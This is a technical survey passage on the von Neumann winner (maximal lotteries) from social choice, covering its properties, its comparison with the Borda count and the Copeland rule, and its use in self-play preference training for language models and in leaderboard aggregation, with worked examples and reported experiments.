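### Kreweras, Fishburn and later rediscoveries

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail under the name "maximal lotteries", which social choice theorists still use. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, list rediscoveries by political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in 2015. They wanted a goal for systems, such as search engines, that learn from users' comparisons, and they couldn't assume that a Condorcet winner would exist.

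The versions differ in how they measure a majority. Kreweras used only which side won each majority vote, not the margin. In the cycle example, his version gives each response a probability of one-third. Fishburn allowed several measures, including the margin.

In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen reached the rule by asking how to compare two voting systems. They call one system better than another if voters, on average, prefer its winners. By this measure, no system can beat the von Neumann winner on any set of ballots, because that winner's expected margin against any other choice is at least zero.

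They also measured the von Neumann winner's advantage in 10,000 simulated elections, each with five candidates and 100 voters placed at random on a sphere, where voters preferred closer candidates. In head-to-head votes, the von Neumann winner's choice beat plurality's by an average of 3.0 percentage points, instant runoff's by 1.4 and the Borda count's by 0.25. This measure favors the von Neumann winner by design, so its lead over the Borda count is small. About 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, which the Borda count often chooses too.

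### Which responses can get any probability

The von Neumann winner gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. Suppose a distribution w gives some probability to outside responses, and let u be w with those responses removed and the rest scaled up. Against u, w's responses from inside the Smith set tie on average and its responses from outside lose, so w loses to u and can't be a von Neumann winner. If w has no probability inside the set, it loses to every member. A Condorcet loser therefore gets no probability, and neither does a response D that every annotator ranks below the three in the cycle example.

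A response also gets no probability if every annotator prefers the same other response to it. Moving its probability to the preferred response would produce a distribution that beats the original, but no distribution beats a von Neumann winner.

A von Neumann winner tends to give probability to only a few options. Dudík and colleagues computed von Neumann winners for more than a million groups of search rankers, the same programs they used to test how often Condorcet winners exist. None gave probability to more than five rankers, and the vast majority gave it to one or three. Brandl and colleagues cite simulated elections with up to 30 candidates in which, on average, fewer than four had any chance of winning. Neither result involves responses to a prompt, where near-copies could increase the number that receive probability.

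The von Neumann winner can exclude the response that both the Borda count and the Copeland rule rank first. In an example from Dudík and colleagues, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with 75% of the votes. A fourth response beats two of them by 60 to 40, loses to the other by 75 to 25, and beats a weak fifth response. It has the most majority wins and the highest Borda score. But an even mixture of the three in the cycle gets about 52% of the votes against the fourth, so the von Neumann winner gives each of the three a probability of one-third and the fourth none. Such cases were rare among the search rankers, where more than 99.9% of von Neumann winners gave some probability to a response that the Copeland rule ranked first.

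### Copies and irrelevant responses

Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the total probability the von Neumann winner gives to that option and its copy. Suppose developers add a copy of B to the cycle example and annotators split evenly between the two. The von Neumann winner still gives A a probability of 0.4 and C 0.2, and the two copies of B share the remaining 0.4. Every expected margin stays the same, because A and C do equally well against either copy. Under the Copeland rule, adding the copy breaks a three-way tie and makes A win.

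If a majority of annotators prefer one version of B, even just 55%, that version takes all of the 0.4. The probabilities of A and C stay the same, provided every annotator ranks the two versions next to each other.

Developers can also delete any response with zero probability, and the distribution will still meet the condition against every remaining response. In the 60–40 example, deleting C changes the Borda winner from B to A, but the von Neumann winner is A either way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites this protection from irrelevant responses as a reason to train language models toward the rule. The protection covers only responses with zero probability. In the cycle example, C has a probability of 0.2, and deleting it would give A all the probability.

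Unlike Borda scores, the von Neumann winner doesn't in principle depend on how often each response appears in comparisons. It must at least tie with each opponent separately, so a rare response counts as much as a common one.

### How randomizing reconciles Condorcet and Borda

As the earlier proof showed, a rule that returns a single winner can't meet both the Condorcet criterion and consistency. In that proof, the rule chose B for a first group, which had the preferences of the cycle example, and for a second group, whose Condorcet winner was B. But A was the Condorcet winner of the two groups combined.

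Declaring A, B and C tied in the cycle doesn't help. B would then be an acceptable winner for both groups, so it would have to be acceptable for the combined group, where the Condorcet criterion permits only A. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule that returns a winner or a set of tied winners can meet both requirements. Brandl and Brandt note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) that with three options, the conflict can arise with nine voters but not with fewer.

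The von Neumann winner avoids the conflict because it differs between the two groups. It is a mixture of 40% A, 40% B and 20% C for the first group, and B alone for the second. Consistency restricts the combined result only when the groups share a winning distribution, so the rule can choose A when they are combined.

If a distribution w is a von Neumann winner in each of two groups, it is also a von Neumann winner in the combined group. The combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins, so w's expected margin against every output remains at least zero.

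Brandl and colleagues prove that the von Neumann winner is the only rule that meets two conditions:

- **Population-consistency:** if two groups of voters choose the same distribution, the combined group chooses it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding variants of an option doesn't affect the other options' probabilities, and the variants share their probability as they would if they were the only options.

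They also assume some milder conditions: the rule must treat voters alike, it must normally return a single distribution, and very small groups of voters can at most break ties. Each of the two main conditions is necessary. The Borda count and random dictatorship, which returns the favorite of a randomly chosen voter, both satisfy population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing every margin before solving the game produces a rule that satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency.

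In another version of the theorem, the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, independence of clones and the Condorcet criterion. No rule that returns a winner or a set of tied winners satisfies both population-consistency and independence of clones.

The original proof described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend it to electorates with a finite number of voters. Both versions assume an unlimited supply of possible options, which suits language models because they can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. Brandl and Brandt show that with a finite supply, other rules can meet the conditions too.

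Brandl and colleagues present the theorem as one way to resolve the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since the rule it identifies combines the consistency of Borda's rule with Condorcet's criterion. But this rule always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks B should win the 60–40 example because all annotators rank it first or second. The theorem also depends on population-consistency, which Maskin considers a very strong condition.

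### Sudden changes and near-copies

With only two responses, the von Neumann winner is the one the majority prefers. The model should therefore always produce A if 50.1% of annotators prefer it, and never if 49.9% do. Under random dictatorship, that drop in support would only lower A's probability from 50.1% to 49.9%.

Developers estimate vote shares from samples, so a small error can reverse the result. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) point out that a slight change in the margins can greatly change the von Neumann winner's distribution but only slightly change its performance. Suppose no estimated margin is off by more than 0.05. A von Neumann winner computed from the estimates then has a true expected margin of at least −0.05 against every response, so it gets at least 47.5% of the votes, compared with at least 50% for the true von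 Neumann winner.

The Borda winner also changes suddenly when one response's score overtakes another's, but the scores change gradually, and developers can see from two close scores that the result could easily have gone the other way. The von Neumann winner gives A a probability of 1 whether its narrowest majority is 51% or 99%.

Exact copies are harmless, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the distribution however close they are to the originals. Suppose developers add a second version of A, with one word changed, to the 60–40 example, and 51% of annotators prefer it to the original. A's probability drops from 1 to 0, and the new version gets probability 1. This violates Procaccia and colleagues' requirement that a near-copy barely change the results for existing responses, but users would hardly notice because the two versions are almost the same.

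The effect is more serious when different responses are nearly tied. If annotators split evenly between A and B, any mixture of the two is a von Neumann winner. If we then add a reworded B that gets 50.1% of the votes against A and more than half against the original B, the reworded version takes all the probability, and the model should never produce A.

### Misreporting and extra support

In 1977, Allan Gibbard characterized the randomized rules that never reward misreporting. His result implies that any such rule must be a random dictatorship if it never selects an option that everyone likes less than another. The von Neumann winner never selects such an option and is not a random dictatorship, so annotators can sometimes manipulate it by misreporting their preferences.

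In the cycle example, 40% of annotators rank B, C, A. Suppose a quarter of them claim to prefer C to B. B's margin over C falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the probabilities become 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. By ranking B below C, these annotators have made their favorite, B, more likely and their least favorite, A, less likely.

Brandl and colleagues report that individual voters can't manipulate the rule when there is a Condorcet winner, but that coordinated groups can sometimes manipulate it. A large group can succeed even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose 49% of annotators rank B, A, C; 26% rank A, B, C; and 25% rank C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, because 51% prefer it to B and 75% prefer it to C. If the 49% group pretends to rank B, C, A, then C appears to beat A by 74% to 26%, which creates a cycle. The probabilities become 50% for A, 48% for B and 2% for C, so the group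 gets its first choice almost half the time instead of never, with little risk of getting C.

A response can also lose probability because annotators have moved it up. Suppose we double the number of annotators in the cycle example, with half of the new annotators ranking B, A, C and half ranking C, A, B. The new rankings cancel each other out, so every margin halves and the probabilities stay at 40%, 40% and 20%. Then 10% of all annotators switch from B, A, C to A, B, C. A's margin over B rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and no other margin changes. But A's and B's probabilities each fall from 40% to 29%, and C's rises to 43%. Only C beats A, so when A's margin over B grows, the distribution must give C more probability to avoid losing to A. Rivest and Shen observe that such reversals can occur even in the simplest cycle.

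The rule does guarantee that A won't lose probability relative to B when annotators move A above B. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* lists eleven voting paradoxes and marks maximal lotteries as free, without qualification, of all except harm from additional support.

### Leaving the answer to chance

When majorities cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance. Rivest and Shen quote the economist Roger Myerson's objection that randomizing makes the outcome depend on factors unrelated to voters' preferences. They reply that always making the same choice in a cycle is worse, because voters would on average prefer another rule. If a model always answers with B in the cycle example, 60% of annotators would prefer a model that always answers with A.

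The reply concerns averages over many draws, but once the model has produced A, 70% of annotators would still have preferred C. Brandl and colleagues therefore think randomizing suits decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next, better than a presidential election. A chatbot that answers similar questions thousands of times is closer to the repeated decisions, although a person who asks it one important question gets only one draw.

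People may also judge a mixture differently from its parts. The definition assumes that a mixture's share of the votes is the average of its responses' shares. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate how this assumption can fail with a comfortable and a fast way of driving an autonomous car. 60% of the people asked prefer the comfortable one, so it is the von Neumann winner. An equal mixture should get only 45% of the votes against the comfortable one, yet a majority prefers the mixture to either. They saw a similar trend in a user study of self-driving policies. Annotators of language models usually judge one response at a time, so their votes can't show whether users would like a model whose answers vary.

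Developers who want to avoid randomness can use Rivest and Shen's variant, which always chooses the response with the highest probability. It did about as well as the randomized rule in their simulations, but it loses the guarantee of never being beaten on average. In the cycle example, A and B tie for the highest probability. Rivest and Shen break such ties alphabetically, so the variant would always choose A, which loses to C by 70 to 30.

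### The three rules compared

The table applies when the preference matrix is complete and the Borda count and the Copeland rule can score each response independently. It does not account for exact ties except where noted.

| | Borda count | Copeland rule | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Scores | Scores | Probabilities |
| Result in the 60–40 example | B | A | A |
| Result in the cycle example | B | Three-way tie | 40% A, 40% B, 20% C |
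| Always chooses the Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always chooses a response that a majority ranks first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never chooses a Condorcet loser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses only from the Smith set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never chooses a response that everyone likes less than another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns the majority-consistent ranking if there is one | No | Yes | Returns no ranking |
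| Consistent when groups combine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Satisfies Maskin's modified IIA | Yes | No | Returns no ranking |
| Unaffected by deleting a response it doesn't choose | No | Only with a Condorcet winner | Yes |
| Unaffected by exact copies | No | Only with a Condorcet winner | Yes |
| Unaffected by near-copies | No | No | No |
| Unaffected by how often each response is sampled | No | Only with a Condorcet winner | Yes |
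| Takes account of the size of majorities | Yes | No | Only without a Condorcet winner |
| Moving a response up never hurts it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never rewards misreporting | No | No | No |
| Leaves the choice to chance | Only to break ties | Only to break ties | When there is no Condorcet winner |

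## Using the von Neumann winner in training and in model evaluation

A linear program can't find the von Neumann winner among all the texts a language model could produce, because it needs a separate probability for each text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) has 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Developers can instead approach the von Neumann winner through self-play, which compares a model's responses with one another.

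### Rewards that change with the policy

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their version Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). For a language model, each round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare each pair, using either annotators or a model that predicts their votes.
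3. Reward each response with its average margin over the others.
4. Make responses with high rewards more likely, then start again.

With exact rewards, a round looks like this:

r(y) = average of M(y,z), with z drawn from the current policy π

new π(y) = π(y) × e^(η r(y)) / Z

where η sets the size of the step and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A response's average margin is twice its Borda score minus 1, where the comparison distribution is the current policy. An ordinary reward model keeps the comparison distribution of its training data. In self-play, the distribution changes with the policy, so a response that scores well only by beating poor responses loses its advantage as those responses become rare.

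When self-play in the 60–40 example starts from equal probabilities with η set to 0.5, the first rewards are 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.40 for C, so B, the Borda winner, gains the most at first. But B's reward is higher than A's only while C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. After three updates C's share is 17%, and from then on A, the Condorcet winner, gains on B. A becomes the most likely response after seven updates and reaches 99% after about 55.

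Developers can get part of this effect by retraining a reward model on fresh responses, which also changed the winner from B to A in the earlier example. Swamy and colleagues suggest that frequent enough retraining may reach the von Neumann winner on average. In the cycle example, no single set of rewards can do this. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, training on fixed rewards puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for highest, every split among them gets the same average reward, so nothing leads the policy to 40%, 40% and 20%.

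### The average policy and the last policy

At 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, all three rewards in the cycle example are zero and the policy stops changing. Self-play that starts from equal probabilities never settles there. B becomes more common first, then A, which beats B, then C, which beats A, and then B again. With very small steps, the policy keeps circling. The probabilities of A and B each swing between about 26% and 55%, and that of C between about 10% and 33%. Over a full circuit, they average 40%, 40% and 20%.

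Larger steps make the policy spiral outward. Let w be the von Neumann winner, and measure the policy's distance from it by the average of log(w(y)/π(y)) over responses drawn from w. Each update changes this distance by

log Z − η × (average reward of responses drawn from w)

In the cycle example, w ties with every policy, so the last term is zero. Z is the average of e^(η r(y)) over the current policy's responses. Their average reward is zero because a policy ties with itself, and the exponential function is convex, so Z is greater than 1 unless all the rewards are equal. The distance therefore grows with every update.

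The average of all the policies still converges, because standard update rules, including the one above with suitable step sizes, keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Regret is the total margin that the best single response would have gained against the T policies, minus the total that the policies gained against themselves. The second total is zero because each policy ties with itself, so regret divided by T is the largest expected margin that any response has over the average policy. This margin shrinks toward zero as T grows, as the definition of a von Neumann winner requires.

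Older methods trained two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If two policies start this game identical and use the same update rule, they receive the same rewards and so remain identical.

They also bound how far the average policy can fall short. With n possible responses, each treated as a single choice, the shortfall after T rounds is at most 8√(log n / T). When one response beats all the others by a clear enough margin, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. For the 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, the general bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 7 million rounds, each requiring exact rewards for every response. The theorem supports the method in principle, but real training depends on the neural network generalizing from a few samples.

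Using the average policy would mean storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. Developers prefer to keep a single version. The practical form of SPO returns the version that does best on validation data, and the theorem about the average policy doesn't cover that version.

### Tests of SPO on simulated preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated control tasks, not on language models. In one test, three simulated groups ranked three options differently, so that the majority preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner for a range of group sizes. A continually retrained reward model typically led to a policy that always chose one option.

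Another test used a simulated four-legged robot. On a circle around the robot's starting point, the simulated preference favored positions up to 45 degrees ahead of the robot's own, so every position lost to another. The von Neumann winner spreads its probability evenly around the circle. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly swept around the circle, covering it over time as the result about averages predicts.

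SPO was less reliable when the researchers randomly reversed some of the labels. It matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out random errors across many comparisons, whereas SPO used each label directly. This matters because human labels contain many such errors, although developers could reduce the problem by first fitting a model that predicts votes.

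### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues took that approach in 2023, when they introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). Developers first train a preference model on annotators' comparisons. Given a prompt and two responses, y and z, the model predicts P(y beats z). Because it doesn't have to give each response a single score, it can predict all three majorities in the cycle example.

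Two policies then compete, and the preference model supplies the votes. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and here both players use the same one.

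Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, reaches it as follows:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy.
2. Sample a response from the current policy and another from the opponent.
3. Reward the current policy's response with its predicted share of the vote.
4. Update the policy and form a new opponent.

The reference policy pulls the current policy inward, which damps the circling. In theory, this makes the last policy converge, so developers don't need the average. But it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, which usually differs from the von Neumann winner.

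*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the two coincide when τ is zero. If ties count as half a vote, a policy's share of the vote is one half plus half its margin, so the same policies guarantee the largest share and the largest margin. The usual objective doesn't account for ties, but this makes no difference if indifferent annotators pick at random.

A preference model takes more computation to use than a reward model. Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight calls to a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 28 predictions from a preference model. Even the simplest use of a preference model needs two responses to each prompt, because the model does not score responses individually.

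Many later algorithms are designed to find the same equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues highlight EGPO, from 2025, for its strong guarantee about the last policy. It uses an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the rewards there, and uses them to update the original policy. When B is becoming more common in the cycle example, the rewards for A are already higher after the trial step, so the policy shifts toward A sooner.

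### A language model trained on known preferences

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* contains the clearest test of aggregation in a language model. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for its favorite color and drew 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. They trained one copy by standard RLHF and another by SPO, with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

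| Simulated preferences | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% rank blue, red, green; 40% rank red, green, blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three equal groups in a majority cycle | Always one color, here green | About a third each |

The first row is the 60–40 example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Both methods did what the theory predicts, and removing green changed only the RLHF result. In the equal cycle, all three colors have the same Borda score, so small training errors determined the RLHF result.

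These were close to ideal conditions. There were only three acceptable answers, and SPO looked up vote shares in the dataset instead of using a preference model. The researchers also made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colors, so that none would disappear. The experiment shows that a language model can learn the von Neumann winner when the vote shares are known, but it doesn't test whether a preference model can estimate those shares accurately for long answers.

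### Payoffs other than the margin

The game can use payoffs other than the margin. In 2025, Shi and colleagues studied which payoffs preserve the Condorcet criterion and the restriction to the Smith set. A payoff preserves both if it is positive for the response the majority prefers and if swapping the two responses only flips its sign, because the earlier proofs used only these properties of the margin. Such payoffs can still change the probabilities within a cycle. In the cycle example, cubing the margins gives A and B 47% each and C 6%, instead of 40%, 40% and 20%.

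Other plausible payoffs meet the Condorcet criterion but can choose responses outside the Smith set. One is the logarithm of the vote share, which appears in the standard loss for reward models. A Condorcet winner guarantees log 0.5, and every other response gets less than that against it, so the Condorcet winner is still chosen. But the two sides' payoffs, such as log 0.49 and log 0.51, don't sum to zero, which matters when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three equal groups rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Now add a response D that 49% of each group rank first and 51% rank last. D loses to each of the others by 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet loser. No mixture of A, B and C can guarantee an average log share above −0.73, while D guarantees −0.71. A player who wants the best guarantee would always choose D, because a heavy defeat lowers the log share more than an equally large win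 raises it.

### Stackelberg learning

With ordinary margins, the von Neumann winner still leaves the answer to chance when majorities cycle. Pásztor and colleagues remove the randomness by having the players move in turn, as in the games that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed. The Leader answers the prompt, and the Follower reads that answer and tries to produce one that annotators prefer to it. The Leader therefore learns to give answers that are hard to improve on.

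If neither player has a penalty, the Leader can always give the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the cycle example, the Follower answers B with A, A with C, and C with B. The Leader then gets 40% of the vote with B but only 30% with A or C, so it chooses B. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it, because nothing beats it.

This rule can choose an output outside the Smith set. In the example with D, A, B and C each lose to another of the three by two to one, while D's worst defeat is 51 to 49, so the Leader chooses D, the Condorcet loser. The Follower would replace D with A, B or C, but only if the user asks for a second answer.

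The main attraction of the Leader-Follower method is its performance when a user asks for repeated answers. Suppose three equal groups of users have preferences that form a cycle over three responses, and a user keeps asking until their favorite appears. Independent draws from the von Neumann winner include the favorite 56% of the time within two answers and 70% within three. If the Leader chooses the first answer at random and the Follower responds to each answer in turn, these figures rise to 67% and 100%.

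In practice, one language model plays both roles. As the Follower, it sees the earlier answer and an instruction to improve it. The researchers let the Follower learn faster than the Leader so that the Leader could anticipate its improvements. As with SPO, the convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from training, not the last one.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They estimated preferences from human ratings in HelpSteer2, which cover five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. Each cell shows the share of the vote that the preference model predicts for the row.

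| | Against the original model | Against RLHF | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| **Nash-MD** | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| **Leader** | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| **Follower** | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The Leader and Nash-MD were practically tied. The Follower's gain came from a second attempt, which the other methods didn't get. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, the revisions scored 49.3% against the originals, so training for revision did matter. People supplied the ratings, but the researchers relied on the five attributes for diversity, so the test concerns conflicts between criteria as well as between people. The researchers also used the same preference model for training and evaluation, which may favor methods that optimize its predictions directly.

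In a larger test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the verdicts of a single AI judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, its length-corrected win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. On a test of following precise instructions, the DPO model scored 75.2%, the Leader 71.7% and the Follower 61.9%. These results show that the method works at that size, but they don't test how well it aggregates disagreements between people, because all the verdicts came from one judge.

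### Averages that hide heavy defeats

Self-play rewards a response's average share of the vote, which can hide very uneven results. Against an even mixture of the responses in the 60–40 example, B averages 63% and A 57%, but B's lowest share against any one response is 40%, while A's is 50%. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a risk measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A measure that counted only the worst result would favor A from the start.

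They prove that one policy playing against itself is still enough, even though risk measures don't preserve averages. If the penalty for leaving the reference policy is large enough relative to risk aversion, the last policy converges too. Developers can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators, so that a response that one group strongly dislikes scores badly. This requires each group's vote shares, which a pooled preference matrix doesn't contain.

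### How leaderboards combine votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compares finished models by fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model to its visitors' pooled votes. If every pair of models meets equally often, the scores rank models by average win rate, as in Zermelo's chess tournaments, so the leaderboard is a Borda count with models as candidates. If some pairs meet more often than others, the scores adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

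A leaderboard can therefore rank a model below one that it beats head-to-head, and adding copies of a model can change the order, as in the 60–40 example. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that developers can easily release several minor variants of a model.

The von Neumann winner avoids these problems. It assigns each model a probability, and the models with positive probability form a top tier. Since there are only dozens of models, a linear program is enough to find the winner.

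However, the result can depend heavily on who votes. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two groups and three models. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others and Model 2 to Model 3, all by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by 80 to 20, so their preferences form a cycle. If 51% of the votes are in English, the von Neumann winner is Model 1 alone, despite Spanish speakers' strong preference for Model 3. If 49% of the votes are in English, the von Neumann winner gives Models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each and Model 2 a probability of 1%.

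### Lotteries that protect each group

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities w(y) to

maximize the minimum, over group weights g and opponents z, of sum over y of w(y) M_g(y,z)

where M_g is the margin when the groups have weights g. A setting ρ between 0 and 1 limits how much weight can move from some groups to others. With ρ at 0 the result is the von Neumann winner for the actual mix of voters. With ρ at 1 the lottery maximizes the result in the worst-off group.

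In the example above, setting ρ to 1 gives Model 1 a probability of two-thirds and Model 2 one-third. This lottery gets at least 40% of the vote from each group against every model, while Model 1 alone gets only 20% from Spanish speakers against Model 3. The lottery includes Model 2 because both groups prefer it to Model 3. However, English speakers, who would always choose Model 1, sometimes get a model they like less.

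If one model beats every other in all groups, a robust lottery always chooses it, and adding weaker variants of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities. But a robust lottery isn't population-consistent when there are three or more models, and population-consistency is one of the conditions that single out the von Neumann winner.

The researchers tested the method on 37,109 human votes from LMArena, cast from April to July 2025 and comparing 23 models. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The von Neumann winner was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery with ρ at 1 used four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, raising ρ improved the result in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between results on the original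 votes and on the held-back votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2. The pattern was similar on HUMAINE, another set of human votes, grouped by voters' ethnicity.

How much the language groups disagree is less certain. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups had opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time. But one of those pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, had only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. With so few votes, two evenly matched models would often appear to divide the groups by chance, and these five pairs were the most extreme of 253. The improvement on held-back votes is stronger evidence that the groups differ.

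A service that can see the language of a prompt could compute a von Neumann winner for each language, if it had enough votes, and use that to choose the model instead of using one lottery for everyone. A robust lottery is more useful when the service can't identify a user's group, or when it has to pick a small set of models before knowing who will use them.

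## The effect of staying close to a reference model

Almost all practical training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, whether it uses a reward model or a game. The penalty changes the outcome under both rules. If it is strong enough, even the game can favor the Borda winner over the Condorcet winner.

### Why developers penalize distance

The penalty keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as drift away from the good responses that the data cover, and addresses it with a penalty based on a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. Lambert calls the problem over-optimization and describes the penalty as one of several ways to prevent it.

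A weak penalty also magnifies small differences between rewards, as Halpern and colleagues point out. In the 60–40 example, B's fitted reward is only 0.31 higher than A's. If the penalty strength (β or τ in earlier formulas) is 0.1 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

### The two regularized solutions

With a reward model, the best policy has the form already used to derive DPO:

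π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/t) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the game, a player who faces a fixed opponent has the same problem, except that a response's reward is its share of the vote against that opponent. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(W(y)/t) / Z

W(y) = average of P(y beats z), with z drawn from π

A response compared with itself gets half a vote. Because W depends on π, the policy appears on both sides of the equation, so training has to approach the solution step by step. Horwitz and colleagues call this solution a quantal response equilibrium and note that it is unique.

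To see why, suppose two policies, π and ρ, both satisfy the equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting shows that t × log(π(y)/ρ(y)) equals y's win rate against π minus its win rate against ρ, plus a constant. Now average each side over π's responses and subtract its average over ρ's. The left side becomes t times the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the policies, which is positive unless they are identical. The right side becomes

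P(π beats π) − P(π beats ρ) − P(ρ beats π) + P(ρ beats ρ) = 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0

So the policies must be identical, whereas without a penalty, ties can give the game several solutions.

### The 60–40 example with a penalty

The following calculation is original, but it takes only a few lines to check. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and annotators compare each pair equally often.

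Under reward learning, B has the highest fitted reward, so it is the most likely response at every value of t.

In the game, let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities for A, B and C. B's win rate minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1, as in the earlier calculation of Borda scores. With equal reference probabilities, A and B are equally likely only if their win rates are equal, which requires c = 0.2 and therefore a = b = 0.4. The win rates are then 0.56 for A and B, and 0.26 for C. Since A is twice as likely as C,

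e^((0.56 − 0.26)/t) = 2, so t = 0.3 / log 2 ≈ 0.43

The equilibrium changes continuously with t, so the lead can switch between A and B only at this value. When the penalty is very strong, all three probabilities are close to one-third, which puts c above 0.2 and B ahead. As t approaches zero, the policy approaches the von Neumann winner, which is A. So B leads when t is above about 0.43, and A leads below that.

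| Penalty t | Reward learning (A, B, C) | Game (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 51%, 11% | 36%, 37%, 27% |
| 0.43 | 32%, 66%, 2% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| 0.2 | 18%, 82%, 0% | 49%, 40%, 11% |
| 0.1 | 5%, 95%, 0% | 64%, 31%, 5% |

The same t is a weaker penalty under reward learning, because rewards are spread more widely than vote shares. But this doesn't explain the difference in order. IPO, which maximizes the Borda score directly, also uses vote shares, yet B still leads at every t under IPO because the opponents stay fixed.

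Other penalties that treat the responses alike produce the same crossover probabilities, since A and B still have equal win rates only when c is 0.2. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use a regularized game to choose which language models suit a given prompt. Their usual penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, plus a cost for each model. In the 60–40 example with no costs, the probabilities of A and B cross when λ is 3, again at 40%, 40% and 20%.

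### Why a strong penalty favors the Borda winner

A strong penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that each response in the game effectively competes against random samples from the reference. A response's win rate is then close to its Borda score, with the reference policy as the comparison distribution. As the penalty weakens, the policy produces C less often, so beating C adds less to B's win rate. A has the highest win rate once C makes up less than a fifth of the responses.

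The crossover depends on the size of the majority. If a share p of annotators rank A, B, C and the rest rank B, C, A, the same steps give

t = p / (2 log((1 − p)/(2p − 1)))

for p between one-half and two-thirds.

| Annotators who rank A first | A leads when t is below |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.08 |
| 55% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.43 |
| 65% | 2.1 |
| Two-thirds or more | any value |

Above two-thirds, A also has the highest Borda score, so the two rules agree. Without a penalty, the game's solution is A with certainty in every row.

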